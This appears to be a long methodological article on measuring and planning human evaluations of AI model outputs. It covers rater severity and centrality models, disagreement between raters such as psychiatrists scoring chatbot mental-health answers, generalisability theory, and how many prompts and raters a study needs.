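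Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, used simulations to test several ways of finding central raters. The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds worked well, and so did even the plain standard deviation of the rater's scores. The correlation between a rater's expected scores and the differences between actual and expected scores also worked well. It is a more formal version of comparing Cara's scores with the other raters' averages in the invented pilot. Infit was unreliable because a central rater's scores can look too predictable, but can instead look erratic if the rater gives similar scores to questions that differ greatly in difficulty.

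Because detecting centrality doesn't correct for it, Jin and Eckes favour a model that multiplies the shared thresholds by a centrality value for each rater. A value of 2 would turn thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5 into −3, 0 and 3. In earlier work on language exams, this correction moved candidates by an average of about five places in a writing test and three in a speaking test.

### Did adjusting for raters change the ranking of AI systems?

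In Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's study, 15 raters gave 6,312 ratings to news summaries from 19 sources: 17 AI systems, human writers, and a method that copied the first three sentences of the article. The raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7.

The raters' tendency to give 7s was strongest for accuracy and coherence. The anchors may be partly responsible, since a summary only had to avoid false or misleading statements to get a 7 for accuracy. At least two people scored 371 of the summaries, and their weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

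The researchers ranked the sources in three ways. By average score, the 11-billion-parameter T5 was the best AI system, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. An item response model without rater terms put the human-feedback model ahead of the one trained on news summaries. When the researchers added rater severity and separate thresholds for each rater, two human-feedback models ranked highest, above T5 and the human-written summaries. They concluded that raw scores had misrepresented the systems, because some had lenient raters and others had raters who were harsh or kept to the middle of the scale.

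This conclusion is doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so adjusting for rater severity should have made little difference to the ranking.

The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source, which makes the results hard to compare. Like the Bradley-Terry model, a Rasch model depends only on differences, so adding 1 to every quality and every severity doesn't change its predictions. Software has to choose a zero point, often by setting the average severity to 0. Suppose sources A and B both have a true quality of 1.0, but A's raters have an average severity of 0.5 and B's have −0.5. If each model sets its own raters' average severity to 0, the estimated quality is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. The adjustment removes differences in severity within each group of raters, but the difference between the groups remains and makes the comparison unfair.

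Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't report any adjustment to put the 19 models on a common scale. They tried a joint model with a term for each source but could not estimate it. One likely reason is that each summary belongs to only one source. Raising a source's term by one logit and lowering the terms for all its summaries by one logit gives the same predictions, so the data can't determine either value. A simpler solution would be to fit one model to all the summaries without source terms, then average the estimated qualities by source.

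Splitting the data also weakened the links between raters. If Ann and Ben score different summaries of the same article, the shared article gives some basis for comparing their severity. A model of a single source includes only one summary of that article, so this link disappears. The most direct links left are the summaries scored by two or more raters, and about 20 of these per source is very few for comparing the severity of up to 15 raters.

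The ranking may also have changed because logits stretch the ends of the scale. In the four-point example, raising the harsh rater's expected score from 3.80 to 3.92 takes as much extra quality as raising it from 2.50 to 3.09. A source with several nearly perfect summaries can therefore rise relative to one whose summaries are all fairly good. The model without rater terms had already changed the order, so rater severity can't be the only reason.

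The findings about individual raters are more convincing. The lenient and severe raters were consistently so with many of the sources, and Rater 10 often had widely spaced thresholds, which suggests centrality. But many of these estimates came from small samples. Each rater gave each source about 22 ratings on average. If each rating included scores for all four questions, that makes an average of about 13 scores per category, and far fewer for the low numbers that raters seldom used.

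### High agreement on categories that don't work

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the same model in *Rating the Raters* to study ratings of hate speech. The raters judged social media comments written by people, not AI outputs, but the study is a useful test of whether raters use all the options on a scale. The human data covered 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, nine of them with five options and one with three.

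Only two of the ten questions, about sentiment and respect, kept all their options in the human analysis. The researchers merged options in the other eight, leaving two questions with four options, one with three and five with two. Those five included the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The people who built the dataset had merged the genocide options after finding that the thresholds didn't work properly.

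Sachdeva and Boudol then had nine AI models answer the original questions about 5,990 of the comments. The thresholds were in order for four questions, including sentiment and respect, but had no general order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet the AI raters agreed well on most questions, including violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758).

Raters can agree closely if they mostly choose the same extreme option and rarely use the ones in between. A comment usually either calls for violence or doesn't, so the middle options may add little. The same is probably true of some questions about AI answers, such as whether they contain dangerous advice. A yes/no question might work just as well for these, while a graded scale makes more sense for rating how clear an answer is.

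Unlike Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, Sachdeva and Boudol linked the scales they had fitted separately for people and AI models before comparing the difficulty of the questions. They shifted the human difficulties by a constant so that the sentiment question had the same position on both scales. This assumes that people and AI models interpret that question in the same way. Using several questions as the link would be safer.

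### Should the data fit the model?

Sachdeva and Boudol follow the Rasch tradition, in which the data must fit the model. In that tradition, researchers should find out why a rater or question fits badly instead of making the model more flexible. Other researchers prefer a model that describes how raters differ, including in how well they distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

The graded-response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, can do this. It predicts the probability of a score of k or higher:

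probability of k or higher = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × quality − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of reaching score k, and a is discrimination, which can differ between questions or raters. If b is 0 and two outputs have qualities of 0.5 and −0.5, a rater with a discrimination of 2 scores the better output k or higher 73% of the time and the worse one 27% of the time. For a rater with a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 56% and 44%.

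The model gives more weight to raters with high discrimination, so it can reduce the influence of someone who clicks almost at random. Robitzsch and Steinfeld expect models that include discrimination to fit rating data better almost always. However, they think equal weights are often more appropriate, because otherwise the data determine how much each rater's judgement counts. Their argument is about validity, and they reject the idea that Rasch models are statistically superior.

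A high discrimination estimate can be misleading. In their essay data, the rater with the highest discrimination was also the harshest, so removing harsh raters would have meant losing someone who apparently separated the students well. But this rater also had the strongest halo effect of the ten. Giving an essay similar scores on all three criteria makes a rater look very consistent, which may have raised the discrimination estimate.

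A rater can also have low discrimination because they notice something the others miss. If one safety specialist scores answers alongside nine ordinary users, the specialist's scores may have little to do with the quality the users are judging. The model would then give less weight to the only rater who notices dangerous advice. It is therefore better to use discrimination to decide which raters to investigate, and to weight raters equally in the main comparison unless one is clearly careless.

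The graded-response model always keeps its thresholds in order, so researchers can't use disordered thresholds to spot a category that is never the most likely score. Cong and colleagues lost the same check by forcing the thresholds in their Rasch model into order. Their human raters used all five categories, but the results don't show whether each category worked.

### Several ratings of the same output

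Suppose ten people score one answer from a chatbot, and researchers use a many-facet model to estimate the chatbot's quality. The model treats the scores as ten independent pieces of evidence about the chatbot, although they are all for the same answer. If that answer was unusually good, adding raters will only make the researchers more confident in an estimate that is too high.

A hierarchical rater model separates the evidence about each answer from the evidence about the chatbot. In the version that Richard Patz and colleagues proposed in 2002, each answer has a true category, such as 3 on a four-point scale. The raters' scores provide evidence about that category, and the true categories of many answers provide evidence about the chatbot. Ten ratings of one answer can establish its category quite firmly, but the model still counts them as only one answer when it estimates how good the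 chatbot is.

Robitzsch and Steinfeld give the formula for a rater's scores:

probability of score k is proportional to exp(−(k − true category − shift)² / (2 × spread²))

A harsh rater has a negative shift, and an inconsistent rater has a larger spread. If an answer's true category is 3, a rater with a shift of −0.5 and a spread of 0.5 has a 49% chance of rating it 2 and the same chance of rating it 3. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) also models how well a rater can detect the true category.

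For the essay exam, hierarchical models that let raters differ in discrimination and in their use of the categories fitted the scores considerably better than the many-facet models, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. The hierarchical models still left out halo, which was slightly stronger in these data than the tendency of individual students to do better on some criteria than others. They also need more data than a simple Rasch model. A hierarchical model is most useful when a study has several ratings of each answer and several answers from each chatbot. With one rating per answer, a rater's error is hard to separate from the answer's true category.

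### Joining item response models to variance components

*Reducing attenuation bias in regression analyses involving rating scale data* (Glas, Jorgensen and ten Hove, 2024) combines an item response model with generalisability theory. Its examples are about teachers, but the method would work for AI models too. In the first, four raters watched recordings of six lessons by each of 34 teachers and answered questions about each lesson on a four-point scale.

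The item response part converts a rater's answers about one lesson into a single position on a continuous scale, without assuming that the steps between scores are equal. The generalisability part then divides the variation in these positions among the same seven sources as in the invented study of four AI models, with teachers replacing models and lessons replacing prompts.

The researchers estimate both parts together because the positions are uncertain. When they fixed the questions' properties at values from an earlier analysis, the residual variance fell from 0.39 to 0.20, relative to a variance of 1 between teachers. A two-step analysis could therefore make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

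With four raters and three lessons, reliability was 0.92 for ranking teachers but only 0.43 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.79) for judging their level. The combined model can also calculate reliability at different points on the scale. Reliability for ranking was 0.94 for an average teacher but 0.82 for the one with the lowest scores, consistent with ratings being less informative near the ends of the scale.

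The item response part doesn't always make much difference. In another example, external observers, pupils and the teachers themselves rated 25 teachers. The correlation between the observers' and pupils' ratings was 0.33 using ordinary scores, and only 0.40 in a combined model that assumed all three groups used the questions in the same way. When Glas and colleagues let the questions work differently for each group, the correlation rose to 0.81. That model had nearly 200 parameters, so the exact figure isn't reliable with only 25 teachers. But the model fit much better, which suggests that some of the apparent disagreement about the teachers came from how each group used the questions.

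## Deciding whether disagreement is error or a difference in standards

When one rater gives an AI answer a 2 and another gives it a 5, one may be harsher, one may have been careless, or they may want different things from an answer. Researchers who average the two scores treat these cases alike, although adding more raters would fix only the errors caused by carelessness.

### Three patterns of disagreement

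Suppose four people score the same four answers twice, a few weeks apart. Answers 1 and 3 are short, and answers 2 and 4 are long.

| Answer | Fay, both times | Gus, both times | Hana, first time | Hana, second time | Ivan, both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (short) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 (long) | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 (short) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 (long) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Gus always scores one point below Fay, so they rank the answers identically and differ only in severity. Hana is inconsistent, because her first set of scores correlates with neither Fay's nor her own second set. Ivan's scores are also uncorrelated with Fay's, but he repeats them exactly. He agrees with Fay about which short answer is better and which long answer is better, but he prefers short answers to long ones.

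After one round, Hana and Ivan look equally unreliable. But averaging over many raters removes noise like Hana's. If raters have preferences like Ivan's, the average still depends on how many of them like short answers.

### Asking raters to score the same output again

Elangovan and colleagues point out that systematic errors recur when people repeat the task, while random ones don't. If two raters disagreed only because of random error, they would agree with each other as much as each agrees with their own earlier scores.

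*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) compared people's judgments of event pictures with other people's judgments and with their own earlier ones. The rank correlation was 0.673 between different people and 0.788 between the same people's scores five months apart. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, a rough estimate of how closely two people would agree without random error. They seem to have shared most of their standards, but not all. Five months gave people time to forget their scores, but also to change their standards, so some of the apparent random error may be a real change in judgment.

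A handful of repeated ratings is not enough to measure how consistent raters are with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 82%.

Repeat ratings also can't distinguish a considered standard from a misunderstanding, because someone who misreads the instructions will probably misread them next time. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's real judgement, and lists ambiguous instructions, fatigue and inattention among its causes. To find misunderstandings, researchers need to know raters' reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), people judged whether one sentence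 followed from another and explained their answers, then reviewed their own and each other's explanations. If someone rejects their own earlier explanation, the original answer was probably a mistake. The study found that such mistakes often look like differences of opinion.

### Comparing groups of raters

If a study has several doctors and several patients, researchers can enter the group as a facet:

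score = overall average + output + group + rater within group + output×group + residual

The group component is a constant gap between groups, such as doctors scoring everything half a point lower than patients. The output×group component is a difference in standards, such as doctors preferring thorough answers and patients preferring short ones. Personal tastes unrelated to group are included in the residual with the noise.

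The best-known data for this kind of comparison come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). One part, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A pool of 123 Americans, balanced as far as possible by age and ethnicity, answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

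In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured how much people in each demographic group agreed with each other and with everyone outside the group. They then shuffled the demographic labels many times to see how often random groups would produce results as extreme. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect by itself. White men agreed with each other more than with other people (0.218 against 0.173, on measures like Krippendorff's alpha), while Asian women agreed with each other less (0.073 against 0.134). But each of these two groups had only nine people.

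Most of the disagreement was between people of similar backgrounds. The highest agreement within any reported group was only 0.24, whereas people in the same group would have agreed well if demographic differences explained most of the disagreement. Researchers who want groups with different standards may do better to ask raters what they value than how old they are.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

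Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* that experts' disagreement about AI answers can be a matter of principle. They wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe each problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. Three psychiatrists trained for 90 minutes, then independently scored all 360 answers on eight factors from 1 to 5, with a written anchor for every score. According to the anchors, 5 is always the best score, and for the two harm factors it means no harm.

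| Factor | Average from A | Average from B | Average from C | ICC(2,1) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
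| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Every single-rater ICC was poor, and the ICCs for the three psychiatrists' averaged ratings were only 0.223 to 0.556. The largest gap was 1.69 points, between A and C on boundaries.

The researchers then interviewed the psychiatrists. A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would encourage the user to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might drive them away. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. For boundaries, C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

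Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists have coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores for boundaries gives about 3.2, which is far from C's standard and lower than A's or B's average. The researchers think more training would not help, because the psychiatrists understood the task and agreement would require one of them to give up a defensible position. They also doubt that discussion could uncover a correct answer, and B likewise said that no objective test can identify a good response.

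### Is it severity or a different ranking?

A constant gap between psychiatrists' scores can make alpha negative even when they rank the answers identically. If A gives two answers a 4 and a 5 and C gives them a 2 and a 3, alpha is −0.20. So the negative alpha for boundaries doesn't establish the paper's interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. The ICC for boundaries is evidence against that interpretation. It was low but above zero, which is only possible if answers that one psychiatrist scored higher tended, on average, to get slightly higher scores from the others too.

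ICC(2,1) counts the gap between the raters' averages as error. Judging by the published averages and the spread of A's and C's scores, removing that gap would probably raise the ICC for boundaries from 0.09 to between 0.2 and 0.3. So differences in severity explain much of the low agreement, but the psychiatrists still agreed poorly on the order. For active listening, the averages are so close that removing the gaps would barely change the ICC of 0.295. Some combination of noise and different standards must explain the remaining disagreement.

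The study can't separate those two because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, a limitation Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. They don't report correlations between the psychiatrists' scores for the same factor, which would show how far the rankings differed. They have released the ratings, so other researchers could calculate these correlations.

In the paper, when A gave an answer a 4 for boundaries, C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. This is little evidence of whether A and C would rank the answers in the same order, because C gave a 2 to 92% of all the answers. In effect, C was answering a yes/no question about whether the chatbot had stated its limits, and nearly every answer failed.

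This is good evidence of a different standard, since C's explanation in the interview matches the scores. However, the rubric made the difference hard to avoid because it used a single score for both how clearly the chatbot explained its role and whether it recommended professional help. An answer that sends the user to a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI does only the second. A and C might have agreed completely about what such an answer contained but disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters.

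Other evidence for three coherent philosophies is less convincing. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the most potential harm, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere, but by their rubric C's high scores mean that C saw the least, unless the psychiatrists used the scale backwards. They also report that disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm, although their table shows slightly more for answers that reinforce hallucinations. Their measure of disagreement, the average distance of the scores from their mean, includes differences in how strictly the psychiatrists score overall, so it can't show that they ranked the suicide answers more differently than the ADHD ones.

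Finally, the panel had only one psychiatrist for each of the three philosophies, so the effect of a philosophy can't be separated from that person's habits. A better test would recruit several psychiatrists with each philosophy, record their views before they rate anything, and check whether they agree more with those who share their philosophy. Jafari and colleagues accept that their panel was too small to represent psychiatry, and describe the result as proof that such disagreement can exist.

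A larger panel also disagreed. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' replies were. The correlation between two clinicians was 0.41, and ICC(2,1) was 0.31. The correlation isn't affected by one clinician rating consistently more harshly than another, and it was still low, so differences in harshness can explain only a small part of their disagreement.

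### The argument for keeping disagreement

Some researchers think datasets should preserve each rater's judgement, a view known as perspectivism. Aroyo and colleagues apply this view to safety, which they say depends on culture and social background. They argue that a single "correct" label hides this variation, and that the views of a minority of users may matter for whether a system works well in practice.

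Google's safety experts and the majority of the crowd gave different labels to 34% of the conversations in DICES-350. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. A lower bar for "unsafe" among the experts could explain most of this disagreement, even if both groups would rank the conversations the same way. The difference in strictness would still matter, because a company that blocks unsafe replies would block many more if it followed the experts instead of the crowd.

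Keeping every judgement also keeps the mistakes. Aroyo et al. and Prabhakaran et al. both say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from poor work. For example, the rule of excluding people who give everything the same label would come close to excluding psychiatrist C's scores for boundaries.

The main reply to perspectivism is that somebody eventually has to decide. A company must release one model or another, and a moderator must remove a post or leave it up. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that researchers can legitimately ask raters for their own opinions or ask them to apply a single standard, but should choose between the two in advance. A survey of beliefs should encourage raters to give their own opinions. A company enforcing a content policy needs raters to apply that policy,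 and can treat disagreement as a sign that the guidelines are unclear or that someone misapplied them.

Researchers can keep the separate scores even when they have to make a single decision. If A, B and C all prefer the same model, their different philosophies don't affect the choice. If they prefer different models, someone has to decide how much weight each view gets, because a plain average sets those weights by who happened to be on the panel.

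### What to do about different standards

Narrowing the question usually has the largest effect on agreement. Röttger and colleagues asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group that got a short definition and was asked whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, and 0.78 in the group that followed detailed guidelines. In this study, asking people to apply a common standard raised agreement only when the standard was explained in detail.

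The same approach may work in mental health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on a 30-item form, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. The form settles the issue that divided A and C by classing a failure to disclose that the chatbot is an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because these clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the form, and received feedback between batches. Even then, their most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst.

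The alternatives are to report each group separately or to model the groups together. Suppose five doctors and five patients score every output. The variance is 0.6 between outputs, 0.3 for output×group and 0.9 for the residual. Reliability for ranking the outputs then depends on what the researchers want to know:

| Approach | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One average, meant to hold for other groups too | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3/2 + 0.9/10) | 0.71 |
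| One average, for these two groups only | (0.6 + 0.3/2) / (0.6 + 0.3/2 + 0.9/10) | 0.89 |
| A separate average for each group | (0.6 + 0.3) / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9/5) | 0.83 |
| A narrower question that removes group differences | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9/10) | 0.87 |

Each group's average is quite reliable here even though it comes from only five people, because a group's preferences count as signal when the aim is to learn what that group thinks. If the groups had the same standards, splitting them would only halve the number of raters behind each average.

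A model with an output×group term can adjust for rater severity and show which outputs the groups disagree on. Researchers can also weight the groups to match the people who will use the system. However, the model requires several raters in each group, and it can't resolve the disagreement between groups.

A narrower question can make the scores sensitive to the wrong thing. If researchers ask only whether a chatbot identified itself as an AI, raters may agree almost perfectly while ignoring B's concern that a cold answer drives people away. Researchers can guard against this by asking about each concern separately and deciding openly how to combine the results.

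## Deciding how many prompts and raters to use

Researchers can use variance components to predict how well a study would separate models before running it. In generalisability theory, this planning step is called a decision study, or D study. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that prompts and raters can partly substitute for each other. Adding raters helps most when they differ in which models they like, while adding prompts helps most when models do well on different prompts.

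### Five ways to spend 300 ratings

Suppose there is enough money for 300 ratings of each model in the invented study, and each rater scores all the models' answers to a prompt. As before, only three sources of error then affect the comparison:

relative error variance = 0.60 / prompts + 0.05 / raters + 0.90 / ratings

With 100 prompts and three raters who score all of them, the error variance is 0.60/100 + 0.05/3 + 0.90/300 = 0.0257, where the numerators are the model×prompt, model×rater and residual variance components. The model variance is 0.10, so the generalisability coefficient is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.0257) = 0.80. The table compares this design with four others.

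| Design | Model×prompt | Model×rater | Residual | Total error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 1 rater | 0.0020 | 0.0500 | 0.0030 | 0.0550 | 0.65 |
| 100 prompts, the same 3 raters | 0.0060 | 0.0167 | 0.0030 | 0.0257 | 0.80 |
| 60 prompts, the same 5 raters | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0030 | 0.0230 | 0.81 |
| 30 prompts, the same 10 raters | 0.0200 | 0.0050 | 0.0030 | 0.0280 | 0.78 |
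| 300 prompts, a different rater for each | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.0030 | 0.0052 | 0.95 |

The model×rater component is the smallest of the three, but it causes most of the error when there are only one or three raters. If the only rater likes one model's style, that preference affects all 300 of the model's scores. With 300 raters, such preferences almost completely average out.

When the same raters score every prompt, adding raters means using fewer prompts. Giving each rater different prompts avoids this trade-off. If ten raters all score the same 30 prompts, the coefficient is 0.78. If each rater scores a different 30 instead, the study covers 300 prompts with the same number of ratings, and the coefficient rises to 0.91.

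Steen and Markert cite a mathematical result by Judd and colleagues that, for a given number of judgements, giving each rater separate prompts always yields more statistical power than having raters share them. They also tested this by drawing many smaller studies from their own ratings of summaries. The systems' average scores were usually closer to those from the full study, and never further from them, when each rater had separate documents than when raters shared them. Yet of the 95 evaluations of summaries they surveyed, only 26 fully described who rated what, and in nearly all of those a few people judged everything.

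Hiring 300 people to score one prompt each is rarely practical, because each person needs instructions and practice. Thirty raters with ten prompts each would give a coefficient of 0.94, almost as high as 0.95. Having everyone score a few shared outputs is still worthwhile, because a careless rater is hard to spot otherwise.

Asking the same raters to score the same answers again is a poor use of money because it reduces only the random part of the residual, not the effects of the raters' tastes or the choice of prompts. Similarly, Kishore found that rerunning the same AI rater improved reliability least, while using several AI models and several versions of the scoring instructions improved it most.

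Much smaller studies can be enough when the things being compared differ more. In Song and colleagues' study of a Chinese writing exam, two prompts of each type and two raters gave a coefficient of 0.81. With only one rater, the exam would have needed at least four prompts of each type to reach the researchers' target.

### The smallest difference a study can detect

To work out how far apart two models must be before the study is likely to detect a difference, researchers need the standard error of the difference between the models' averages. A coefficient of 0.80 doesn't include this information. Each average has its own error, so the variance of the difference is twice the variance of one average. For 100 prompts and three raters, the standard error is √(2 × 0.0257) = 0.23 points.

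Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when there is one. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall below that threshold half the time by chance. For the observed difference to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

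| Design | Standard error of a difference | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 1 rater | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 100 prompts, the same 3 raters | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 60 prompts, the same 5 raters | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 30 prompts, the same 10 raters | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 300 prompts, a different rater for each | 0.10 | 0.28 |

With a model variance of 0.10, only about one pair of models in six would differ by at least 0.63 points, and just over half would differ by at least 0.28. A study with 100 prompts and three raters would therefore miss most of the real differences between these models, even though its coefficient is 0.80.

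More prompts can't fully make up for having few raters. With the same three raters, the smallest detectable difference would never drop below 0.51 points, however many prompts they rated. Researchers who can find only three neurosurgeons could limit their conclusion to what those three think. The model×rater component would then no longer count as error.

The figures for small groups of raters are also optimistic, because the factor of 2.8 assumes that researchers know the standard error. They actually have to estimate it from the scores, and three raters provide little information about how much raters differ. In a study of only two models, a test that accounts for this would need a true difference of about 0.9 points with 100 prompts and three raters. With 60 prompts and five raters, the required difference would rise only from 0.60 to about 0.65.

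Comparing more models makes a false positive more likely, because each pair of models is a separate test. Four models make six pairs. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by six, which raises the factor from 2.8 to about 3.5. With 300 raters, the smallest detectable difference would then rise from 0.28 to 0.35 points.

### Comparing models on the same prompts

These calculations assume a paired comparison, in which the same person scores both models' answers to each prompt and the researchers analyse the difference between the two scores. The raters can still score each answer separately.

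Without pairing, the prompt, rater and prompt×rater components also count as error. If each model had its own 300 prompts and its own 300 raters, the smallest detectable difference would rise from 0.28 to 0.35 points, and getting back to 0.28 would take about 55% more ratings. The increase is much larger with few raters. If each model had its own 100 prompts and its own three raters, the smallest detectable difference would rise from 0.63 to 1.43 points, mainly because raters differ in severity.

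The analysis has to account for who gave each score. If three people rate everything, a standard test on the 100 prompts treats the prompts as independent evidence, even though the same three people's preferences affect the scores on every prompt. In the invented study, this test would find a significant difference between two equally good models about 25% of the time, instead of 5%. In simulations based on their own data, Steen and Markert found a false positive rate of about 40% with three raters.

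A mixed model with terms for raters and prompts solves this. If each rater has their own prompts, a simpler method, which Steen and Markert also suggest, is to average the scores within each rater's block of work. Thirty raters would then provide thirty independent differences between two models, so an ordinary paired test would be enough.

Using many raters also helps measure how good a model is in absolute terms. The standard error of one model's average is 0.36 points when the same three raters rate all 100 prompts, but 0.09 when a different rater rates each of 300 prompts.

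### Studies that were too small

In 2020, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined 117 comparisons from papers at EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language technology. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. Assuming noisy data, which was typical of the datasets it examined, the paper found that 100 items and three raters gave adequate power only for differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Even with cleaner data, detecting a difference of 0.05 (0.3 points) with 100 items would have required at least ten ratings per item.

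The problem is probably worse for newer models. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that the outputs of high-quality models may differ less often or more subtly, so it takes more judgements to tell them apart.

A study that is too small can also lead researchers to overestimate the differences they find. Suppose two models differ by 0.2 points, and researchers use 100 prompts and the same three raters. They have about a 14% chance of a significant result. But an observed difference must be at least 0.44 points to be significant, so any significant difference will be more than twice the true one. Readers who see only published significant results will think the better model is much further ahead than it is.

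### Is it better to rate more items or collect more ratings of each?

The evidence appears to conflict. One group of studies recommends a single rating per item, while another recommends ten or even a hundred.

The strongest evidence for collecting a single rating per output comes from *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, a Google study of machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in 181 documents translated by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, including a human translation for each language. Three people rated every translation. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings.

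The "stable ranking probability" is the share of pairs of simulated studies in which every significant difference in the first study went in the same direction in the second. One rating for each of n documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of n/2 documents. Having the same person rate all the systems' translations of a document also helped a lot, roughly doubling stability for English–German.

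The study's results on dividing the work among raters were less clear. Equal division made the English–German rankings more stable, but the English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did nearly everything. The researchers suggest this was because the English–Chinese raters agreed well about the systems overall but poorly about individual documents. The simulation may also have favoured unequal division. The English–Chinese data came in two halves, each with its own three raters. If one person rates everything in each half, there are only nine possible combinations of raters, so about one in nine pairs of simulated studies would contain identical scores. I would not treat the English–Chinese result as a reason to use fewer raters.

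Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can be better than fewer ratings of more items. But the people in their data rated things like how toxic a social media comment was, not model outputs. The researchers used those ratings as the answer key and simulated models meant to match them.

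Noise in an answer key can hide the difference between two models. Suppose people would give every comment an average of 3 for toxicity, with a standard deviation of 1 between raters. Model A always predicts 3 and model B always predicts 3.5. If the key uses one person's rating for each comment, model A is off by 0.80 points on average, even though its predictions are perfect, and model B is off by 0.90. If the key uses the average of 25 people's ratings, the errors fall to 0.16 and 0.50, so the gap between the models grows from 0.10 to 0.34.

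With 500 ratings in total, one rating for each of 500 comments puts the models 4.8 standard errors apart, while 25 ratings for each of 20 comments puts them 6.6 apart. The advantage of collecting more ratings per comment nearly disappears if model B's predictions are only 0.1 too high, and it could reverse if the size of its errors varied a lot between comments. This advantage doesn't arise when people rate the outputs themselves and researchers compare the averages, because if one model's answers are really half a point better, the expected gap is half a point however many people rate each answer.

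Whether extra ratings or extra items help more also depends on how researchers score a model's match with the answer key. Homan and colleagues found that extra ratings helped when the score was the average size of a model's errors. When they counted which model was closer to the key on each item, extra items helped more, because a small change in the key seldom changes which model is closer.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found the same kind of split for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". One rating per item was usually best when a model only had to match the majority's label, but the best number was usually well over ten when it had to match the whole distribution of people's answers. For the DICES conversations about chatbot safety, the best numbers were 1 and 80, respectively. Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026) advise in *Building better AI benchmarks*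 that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

### What the simulations assumed about raters

Homan and colleagues treated all ratings as independent, as if each person rated only one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave each one, then compared the results with a version that ignored who rated what.

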